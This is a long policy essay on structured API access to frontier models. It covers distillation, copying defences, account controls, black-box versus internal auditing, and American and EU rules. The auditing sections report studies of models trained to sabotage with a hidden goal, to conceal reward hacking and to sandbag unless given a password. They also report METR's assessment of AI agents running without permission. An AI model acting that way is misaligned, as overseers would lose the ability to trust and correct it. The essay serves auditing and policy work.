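$z_i$ is the token's logit, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the provider's push. Suppose the model would write "so" with probability 60% and "thus" with 40%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus". The probability of "thus" then rises to 64%. If the model had been 99% sure of "so", the same push would raise "thus" only from 1% to 2.7%. The method therefore mostly changes choices the model is unsure about, and most of the model's answers stay correct.

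In one test, the teacher still solved 80% of the problems, while the accuracy of students trained on its answers fell from 62% to about 45%. The altered reasoning mostly looked normal but had oddities, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Customers who read the reasoning would notice these, and a copier might too. The speaker presenting the work expected that people could get around the method by filtering the text. Simpler changes seem to achieve less. In small-scale tests on open models, paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely hurt the student's performance, and removing the reasoning hurt it in mathematics but not in programming.

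Altering answers secretly has a further drawback, because a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects won't know to complain. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement in June of hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 against using the model to develop competing ones. Anthropic said it would make Claude less effective at such work by changing the prompt, steering its activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. A researcher who got poor results from Fable 5 couldn't easily tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its measures against distillation itself, by contrast, were to be visible to users.

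Account checks avoid that problem because customers at least know when they have to prove their identity. Anthropic now asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in connection with distillation, and requires companies to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models.

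Judging by these numbers, copiers can probably get new accounts easily. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Identity checks should make each replacement more expensive, but neither company has published figures on how much. Copiers can also switch to other models. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Z.ai gave up on it and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Z.ai employees judged to be weaker. A provider that protects only its best model may therefore divert copying to its older models or to a competitor's.

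These account controls are less able to stop what Anthropic says SenseTime did, which was to buy transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their requests would not have looked like distillation. Altering Claude's answers would still have affected SenseTime, because the changes stay in the transcripts that vendors sell. But Anthropic would then have to alter its answers to ordinary customers too.

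## What outside auditors cannot do through an API

When providers hide reasoning, drop log-probabilities and close fine-tuning services, they make their models harder to copy, but also harder to examine for dangers. How much this matters depends on P1, the premise that some interventions need access to a model's internals. If auditors can learn what they need from a model's answers, P1 is false for their purposes and API-only deployment limits them little.

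### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors do need more. Their case has four main premises:

- A rigorous audit should find rare failures, explain their causes and give some grounds for confidence about situations nobody has tested.
- Queries alone do this badly.
- Access to internals does it better.
- Developers can give auditors that access without losing control of the weights.

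They conclude that an audit meant to provide more scrutiny should come with more access.

The second premise is the most secure. An auditor with a finite number of queries can find a failure but can't prove that there are none. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{15}$ such sequences, and an auditor trying a million a day would need about 2.7 million years to try them all. A black-box auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, or rely on the model's own explanations of its decisions.

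For the third premise, Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of the model pandering or not pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier could tell them apart, the model would probably not be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This would be better evidence than any number of answers without pandering, but a single classifier may fail just because it is a poor one. A capable model's activations probably reflect a user's politics even if the model doesn't pander, so the test might seldom be able to rule pandering out.

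They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its training data and internal test results. Auditors wouldn't get this information just by having the weights.

The main objection is that well-designed outside tests are often enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, but also notes that such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the provider, and shows how the system behaves in practice.

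*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor then generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur, because its summaries and average scores obscured the incriminating conversations among thousands of others.

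However, these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The researcher also worked at Anthropic and had more information than a customer would. In one of the incriminating transcripts, the model refers to its "hidden goal" in its private reasoning, which Anthropic's API now withholds from customers.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had deliberately given a bias. The more often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias, the more often a black-box auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Hiding the reasoning to stop others from copying the model may therefore make outside audits much less effective.

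### Looking for a planted secret

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a known flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores from a grader instead of doing the task as intended. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

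Four teams are too few to show how much access mattered, especially since auditors differ in skill and can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic avoided these problems in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* by having AI agents play. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time.

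Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. This supports Casper and colleagues, though Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. The data search is also a form of outside-the-box access, so part of the advantage didn't come from access to the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Two methods of planting each behaviour and two of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

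| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuations, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Answers begun by the auditor, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. They get the model to write something other than a normal reply, in response to widely varied prompts from a helper model. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat.

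Tools that read or changed activations helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Honesty steering often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

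The winning black-box tools depend on controlling how the software formats the conversation, which a chat API may not allow. For example, the GPT-3.5 API that Liu and colleagues used for proxy-tuning always started a new answer rather than continuing a partial one. An ordinary customer is closer to the investigator who had only chat and succeeded 35.5% of the time. Providers could help auditors considerably by offering control over formatting, without revealing any weights or activations. That control might also help attackers get past refusals, so a provider would have reason to offer it only to vetted auditors.

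### Models that underperform on purpose

Auditors face a harder problem when a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model deliberately fails tests of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It then got another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models.

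The table gives the auditors' estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They did badly even allowing for the fact that they probably exaggerated some of their estimates, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, but Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, so its errors looked natural. Yew, which they found highly suspicious, was a small, ordinary model with extra layers that did nothing.

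Access to activations could have helped. The auditors had trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect deception. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust the scores enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning worked best. The auditors trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether its score jumped, which exposed Cedar. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's weak task, a set of hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later tried it, and the score rose by about 35 percentage points. But some harmless models also improved, including Baobab, which gained ten points on a science test, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred.

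An auditor could in principle run this test through hosted fine-tuning, without seeing any weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell fine-tuning for their current leading models. The withdrawal of tuning services removed a way to attack these models, but it also removed the most effective method in this game for finding out what a model can really do. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons rather than in response to a password.

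### Access or better tools

In the games above, auditors often had access to internals and got little from it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem was the access or the tools. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

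When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, while the other internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Gradients show which facts affect the decision, whereas most of the other tools mainly detected what the facts were.

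Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision in a new case $X$, $W$ the tool's output, $D$ the decisions already seen and $V$ the model's explanation. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence, the gain in accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision that the auditor couldn't have learned from the rest. If $I$ is 0.005, the gain can't exceed five percentage points. If it is zero, there is no gain, however deep the access.

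All the internal tools in this experiment ran on the same weights, but only one kind worked, so the limiting factor was the quality of the tools rather than access. Access still mattered, because an API customer can't compute the gradients that helped, but the improvement from them was modest.

For auditors, P1 is therefore much weaker in practice than in theory. Still, auditing games may favour outside tests, because the planted flaw usually shows up somewhere in the model's answers. The games don't measure how well an auditor can rule out flaws that nobody has seen, which is where Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers implant these behaviours with narrow fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the same tools would help with behaviours that arise naturally.

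### Why leaks help copiers more than auditors

An auditor has to establish something about the particular model that the provider is running, whereas a copier only needs a model that works. Neither a student model nor a recovered last layer helps an auditor much, because the student may reach the same answers in a different way and the last layer reveals almost nothing about behaviour.

Customers can, however, use log-probabilities to check very cheaply whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities. The test repeats this several times, does the same at a later date, and compares each token's average log-probability between the two dates.

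Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in January, and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.15 in February. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.10. Log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server is handling other customers' requests at the same time. The test therefore repeatedly shuffles the replies from both months into two random groups. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as 0.10, the model has probably changed.

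On small open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes made with low-rank adapters were harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Comparing samples of text instead would cost $146 a year and was much less sensitive.

Auditors can use such checks to decide when to re-examine a model. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees. The test could have detected these changes but not identified their cause, because it can't distinguish a new system prompt from a retrained model or different hardware.

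The test suits auditors because it compares a model only with itself, and its result would be of little use to someone copying the model. But it relies on log-probabilities, which researchers used in 2024 to recover the last layers of models. A provider that stops returning them blocks a minor method of copying, but also removes one of the few precise measurements available to outsiders.

### Access between an API and a copy of the weights

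Providers could give auditors more access than customers get, without handing over a model, most simply through a research API with extra features. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says existing APIs lack the necessary depth and flexibility, citing Bucknall and Trager's 2023 study of the access outside researchers need. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists features that would help, including fine-tuning and access to older versions of a model and to the base model before its chat training.

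With these, an auditor could look for dormant abilities and trace how they developed. With log-probabilities as well, the auditor could estimate, without sampling thousands of answers, how often a model would do something rare. This access would increase the provider's risk of revealing its model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues also worry about what auditors would learn about safeguards, since a leaked record of successful attacks would be valuable to criminals. A dishonest evaluator with access to a version that doesn't refuse could use it to plan a cyberattack.

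A second option is remote measurement, in which auditors send their own code to run on the provider's machines and get back the results. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data they can fully access, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. Auditors could use gradients, switch off parts of the model and train probes, which would give them most of what they'd get from having the weights.

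The results themselves may expose the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that a small sample of weights would reveal little, while the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. For example, an auditor who knows an activation is 2 and its product with a weight is 6 can work out that the weight is 3. Someone therefore has to decide which measurements are safe, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request. Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce the need for trust on both sides, but Charnock and colleagues think the methods must become more efficient first.

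On-site inspection avoids most of these technical problems. The auditor works in a secure room at the company, with full access to the model but no way to remove it. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. The auditor can learn anything current tools can reveal. Information can still leak, mainly through the auditor's memory, since they might pass one company's methods to its competitors, even by accident. But AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, so Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk than auditors.

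### What evaluators have received

Evaluators of leading models have had much less than this. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes including the model's reasoning, and had days instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

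Short deadlines would limit evaluators even if they had better access. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' study had prepared most of their methods in advance and still ran out of time after 240 person-hours. An evaluator with only a few days can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

Access to reasoning has improved the most. In 2025, OpenAI let evaluators from METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, read GPT-5's reasoning, and the evaluators noticed that the model was somewhat aware of being tested. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's summary doesn't mention activations or weights.

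METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly do so on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies' internal information probably mattered at least as much as the models did, because the answer depended on how closely each company watched its agents.

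METR's public report did not need the companies' approval, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw at any point before approving the release of its information, without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did.

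## What structured-access rules should assume about leakage

Anyone writing access rules for a model has to estimate how much its API will leak, usually before anyone has attacked it. The published evidence supports a few working assumptions, some much better than others.

### Assumptions to plan around

Rule-writers should assume that log-probabilities will reveal some of a model's design. They usually reveal the number format of the logits and, if the API also offers logit bias, the hidden dimension and most of the last layer. Rule-writers can be very confident of this because OpenAI confirmed the recovered dimensions. They can be slightly less confident that the rest of the model will stay hidden. No published method recovers more of a large language model, but a government that found one would probably keep it secret.

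A rule should therefore judge features in combination. Providers offered log-probabilities and logit bias for separate, legitimate reasons, and a regulator who reviewed each feature on its own would have approved both.

Structured-access rules should assume that any customer allowed to fine-tune a model can change its safeguards, whatever the customer says the tuning is for. Murphy and colleagues overcame the refusals of all nine models they attacked, and Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. This assumption can be made with high confidence for refusals that developers train into the weights. It doesn't extend to filters that run separately on the provider's machines, although there is only limited evidence that those filters withstand attacks.

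Rule-writers should also expect valuable behaviour to spread, because an API that returns useful text will in time help other developers build models with similar abilities. A model can almost certainly gain something from distillation, which is training on a strong model's outputs, but how much is very uncertain. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

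Rules should be planned around how long it takes for an open-weight model to match the capabilities of the model behind the API. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes a recent case. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Representative Pat Harrigan puts the overall American lead at six to 12 months (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

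Neither figure shows what copying contributed. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a model unaided, and copying cuts that to five. Keeping the weights private would still delay an open equivalent by five months, compared with publishing them on the first day, and perfect defences against copying would add another seven. The five-month figure roughly matches what happened with Mythos Preview, but the 12 is a guess, so nobody can say how many months better defences would gain. An API therefore delays the spread of an ability more than it prevents it, and a planner should count on a delay of months rather than years.

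A provider can withdraw, monitor and repair a model behind an API, which is a real advantage over releasing the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded. The House committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's published model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

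Providers can also repair their APIs, as Google and OpenAI did when they restricted the log-probability attack within about three months of hearing about it. But none of these measures affects the answers that customers have already saved, or the student models they have trained on those answers. The June shutdown also took the models away from every honest customer.

### Choosing features for a dangerous model

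Suppose a provider has trained a model called Kestrel that can, with little help, find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The provider will keep the weights private, but it hasn't decided what the API should offer besides text.

| Feature | Assumed leak | Who gains most | Control that remains | What legitimate users lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Abilities that a student can learn from the answers | Developers of rival models | Filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal, but nothing over students | The use of Kestrel |
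| Log-probabilities | Number format, plus the last layer if combined with logit bias | Rivals curious about the design | Rounding, shortening or removing the list | Confidence scores and a cheap check for unannounced changes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Power to remove trained refusals | People who want forbidden answers | Filters on answers, logs and deletion of the tuned model | Specialised models and a good test for hidden abilities |
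| Visible reasoning | Some of the best training material for a student | Developers of rival models | Hiding later traces, but not recalling old ones | Early warning of errors, and evidence for auditors |

Text alone leaks a good deal. The query quotas that Shevlane suggested to limit copying do little against pools of accounts. If Kestrel's provider allowed each account 1,000 requests a day, a pool of 5,000 accounts, about the size of one that Anthropic banned, could collect five million answers a day. Cutting the quota to 20 would make Kestrel useless to most software companies and still let the pool collect 100,000 answers a day, 100 times the number of examples that s1 needed.

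Kestrel's provider also shouldn't expect to keep attack skills from a rival by refusing requests for exploits. OpenAI's distillation experiment suggests that reasoning traces from harmless programming and defensive work can make a student model better at attacks. The provider should still refuse to write exploits for the public, because that stops many users from getting them directly.

Log-probabilities are the least risky extra to offer. Without logit bias, listing five or 20 per token would reveal Kestrel's number format and give a student model slightly better training data, but neither would help an attacker much. The published evidence suggests that the leading providers have been quicker to remove this feature than its leakage justifies, though they may know of unpublished attacks.

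Fine-tuning is the hardest to allow. Kestrel could cause severe harm without its safeguards, so it fails the test that Murphy and colleagues propose for tunable models. The provider could still let a vetted company tune it for a narrow job, such as sorting bug reports into five categories, and block every answer except the five labels. Each label can carry at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Smuggling out 10,000 bits, or roughly 200 words of uncompressed text, would therefore take

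$$\frac{10{,}000}{2.3} \approx 4{,}300 \text{ answers.}$$

A busy company might legitimately send that many bug reports in a week, so the restriction gives a monitor more time but doesn't remove the need for one. The restriction would also rule out most of what businesses want from fine-tuning.

The provider could give ordinary customers summaries of Kestrel's reasoning and show the raw traces only to auditors. This would not solve the problem O'Shei raised, which is that some customers rely on the reasoning to notice when an autonomous program is going wrong. The provider could monitor the hidden traces itself and alert those customers, but they would then have to trust its monitor.

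With these choices, the public gets text, summaries and a few log-probabilities. Vetted companies can tune Kestrel for narrow jobs, and auditors can read its reasoning and test it with its refusals removed. Some honest people will fail the vetting or never apply, and most of the burden will fall on them.

### Tiers in practice

Anthropic already sells the same underlying model in two tiers, according to its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to general customers, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The tiers differ in what the model will answer, and neither gives customers the weights.

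In June the US government helped decide who got the less restricted tier. Reddie (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which is a sensible group to give a head start in finding software flaws.

Access tiers work well for keeping dangerous answers from the general public, but they do little to prevent copying, because a copier can learn a great deal from the public tier. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). If that is true, stricter vetting of Mythos customers would not have prevented it.

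### What the rules on weights cover

The best-known guidance on protecting models is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded governments. The report also defines five levels of security, but its guidance is not binding.

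RAND's framework lists model extraction and distillation, which can be done through an API, among its threats, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes. But its security levels are meant to protect weights from theft. A provider could reach the highest level and still lose much of a model's ability through answers that customers paid for. RAND later extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Distilled behaviour is even harder to contain because the provider deliberately sends it out every time it serves a customer.

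The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. Companies can use it to show they meet the AI Act's binding requirements, or choose another method (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The requirements took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was scheduled to gain the power to enforce them a year later. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones.

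ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists staged access as one of the code's safety measures and protecting unreleased parameters as one of its security measures. The security commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. A provider could read it as covering distillation campaigns that use fake accounts, since a fake account might count as unauthorised access. The commitment fits much less well when a company buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

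The code exempts a model from the security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is more capable. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But if a developer distils several closed models from their outputs and publishes the weights of a student that surpasses some of them, the code no longer requires the providers of those models to secure their weights.

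### American rules on copying and exports

American officials have issued, withdrawn and replaced several measures since April 2026.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Theft of weights | Copying through outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Issued in April | Not its subject | Promises shared information and best practices |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Passed committee in April, not law by mid-November | Not its main target | Its main target |
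| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October | Not its main target | Would create voluntary standards |
| Commerce Department's June order on Fable and Mythos | Withdrawn on 30 June | Covered export of the models | Limited access, and so copying, for any reason |
| Export classification for model weights | Removed in November | Formerly its subject | Not covered |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November | Not covered | Affects only the copier's computing power |

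The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to deal with copying. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The president could also choose to block their property.

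The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS. Congress had not passed it by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so. The executive branch had not used its existing powers either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that it had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation.

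Adding a company to the US Entity List may not achieve much. Zhipu is already on it, yet Anthropic says the company sent Claude millions of requests this summer, and Zhipu has since published the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks that the US standards agency NIST has identified. Listing makes it harder to buy American goods openly, which matters less to a company that uses fake accounts.

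Export law raises the question of whether answering a prompt from abroad exports the model. Until June, Commerce consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions in which it took that position. The June order rested on the opposite view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one possible defence of the order, that access amounts to release because users can distil the model, and finds it weak. The regulations do not treat potential access as a release. They also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on disclosure to foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reverse engineer it.

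If anything, the comparison favors Commerce, because someone who reverse engineers a program recovers an approximation of its source code, while a distiller gets a different model with different weights. The last layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered would be a better example of technology leaving through an API, but it is useless for hacking.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He didn't concede the legal point, so a later order could revive it.

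In November, the Commerce Department's export bureau issued a rule on "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", which the bureau says addresses chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing in 2025. The rule therefore regulates rented computing but not the purchase of model outputs through an API, and it leaves weights with less specific protection than the 2025 rule had promised.

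### Burdens on research and competition

Rules against copying models can easily end up restricting competition. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, supports the model theft bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Model owners write those terms, and Reuters notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrict using outputs to build competing models. A definition based on them would let a company help decide when a rival's training counts as an attack.

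The bill's sponsor responded to the objection in a June draft, which calls authorised training a legitimate research method and distinguishes it from extraction attacks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That protects researchers who have the owner's permission, but the objection was that the owner can refuse it. The bill's focus on foreign adversaries does more to protect American academics, who are unlikely to be on its list. Foreign researchers with no connection to a distillation campaign have less protection.

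A narrower definition of an attack would answer most of the objection. It could cover only cases that involve fake identities, evasion of a ban or extraction of hidden reasoning, none of which ordinary research needs. The AI Cyber Defense Act would leave NIST to distinguish attacks from the sharing that has helped open models develop.

Restricting API features and checking customers also hinder people who never intended to copy anything. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tools, for example, needed control over formatting that many chat APIs don't offer. The usual remedy is to give vetted researchers separate access, which works well enough for an institute with lawyers and an office, but a graduate student with an unusual idea will probably give up. Providers can limit this harm by applying the strictest rules only to models that have shown dangerous abilities and leaving features such as log-probabilities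 available on the others.

Just Security accepts that sanctions would also burden businesses, by forcing cloud companies to screen more customers and raising hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. It recommends licences and transition periods, which would reduce the disruption but also give copiers more time.

### Sharing data between companies

Copiers move between providers, so each provider would benefit from knowing what the others have seen. The companies worry that sharing this information could break competition law. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that they were sharing little about distillation for this reason, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

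Antitrust law seems unlikely to stop AI companies from sharing limited information about distillation. In 2014, American competition authorities said antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress passed a similar protection the next year. One Just Security contributor, whose organisation has asked the authorities for a statement on AI, thinks narrow sharing about distillation would probably be lawful already. Companies could exchange signs of fraudulent accounts and descriptions of new techniques without discussing prices, products or release dates.

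Privacy is harder. Suppose three providers each wrongly flag one honest customer in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. If each acts only on its own findings, about one customer in a billion loses access to all three. If all three ban anyone whom any of them has flagged, the share is

$$1 - 0.999^3 \approx 0.3\%$$

or three customers in 1,000. Those customers may never learn which company made the mistake. Providers should therefore share evidence about methods more freely than lists of people, confirm a suspicion themselves before banning anyone, and offer an appeal. This would leave copiers more time to move between services, which seems a fair price when the alternative is an industry-wide blacklist.

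### When open models are only months behind

If anyone can soon download a model with the same capabilities, restrictions on an API may mostly inconvenience honest people. The House committees say that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An attacker with such a tool has less need to get past Kestrel's safeguards.

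This objection is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against temporary ones. In five months, a bank or power company that gets access first can repair many of the flaws that a new model can find. Representative George Whitesides, who co-sponsors the AI Cyber Defense Act, makes the same case for using each month to build safeguards. The argument for temporary restrictions works much better for flaws that people can fix than for knowledge that stays dangerous.

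The size of the gap may also depend on leakage. If Chinese developers caught up partly by copying, the small gap doesn't prove that copying is unimportant. Reuters points out that distillation could undercut American limits on chips, because developers can draw on their rivals' models instead of doing all the work themselves. But chip limits also restrain copiers, who need computing power to train their student models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A delay that long could matter more than any defence at the API.

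Restrictions on a model like Kestrel should therefore have a review date. The provider could state publicly which ability each restriction is meant to contain, and pay an outside evaluator to test new open-weight models for that ability every few months. Once one of them matches Kestrel on that ability, a restriction that exists only to contain it should end unless the provider can show that the restriction still prevents some harm. Monitoring can stay, because it lets the provider catch criminals who find Kestrel more convenient than running a model themselves.
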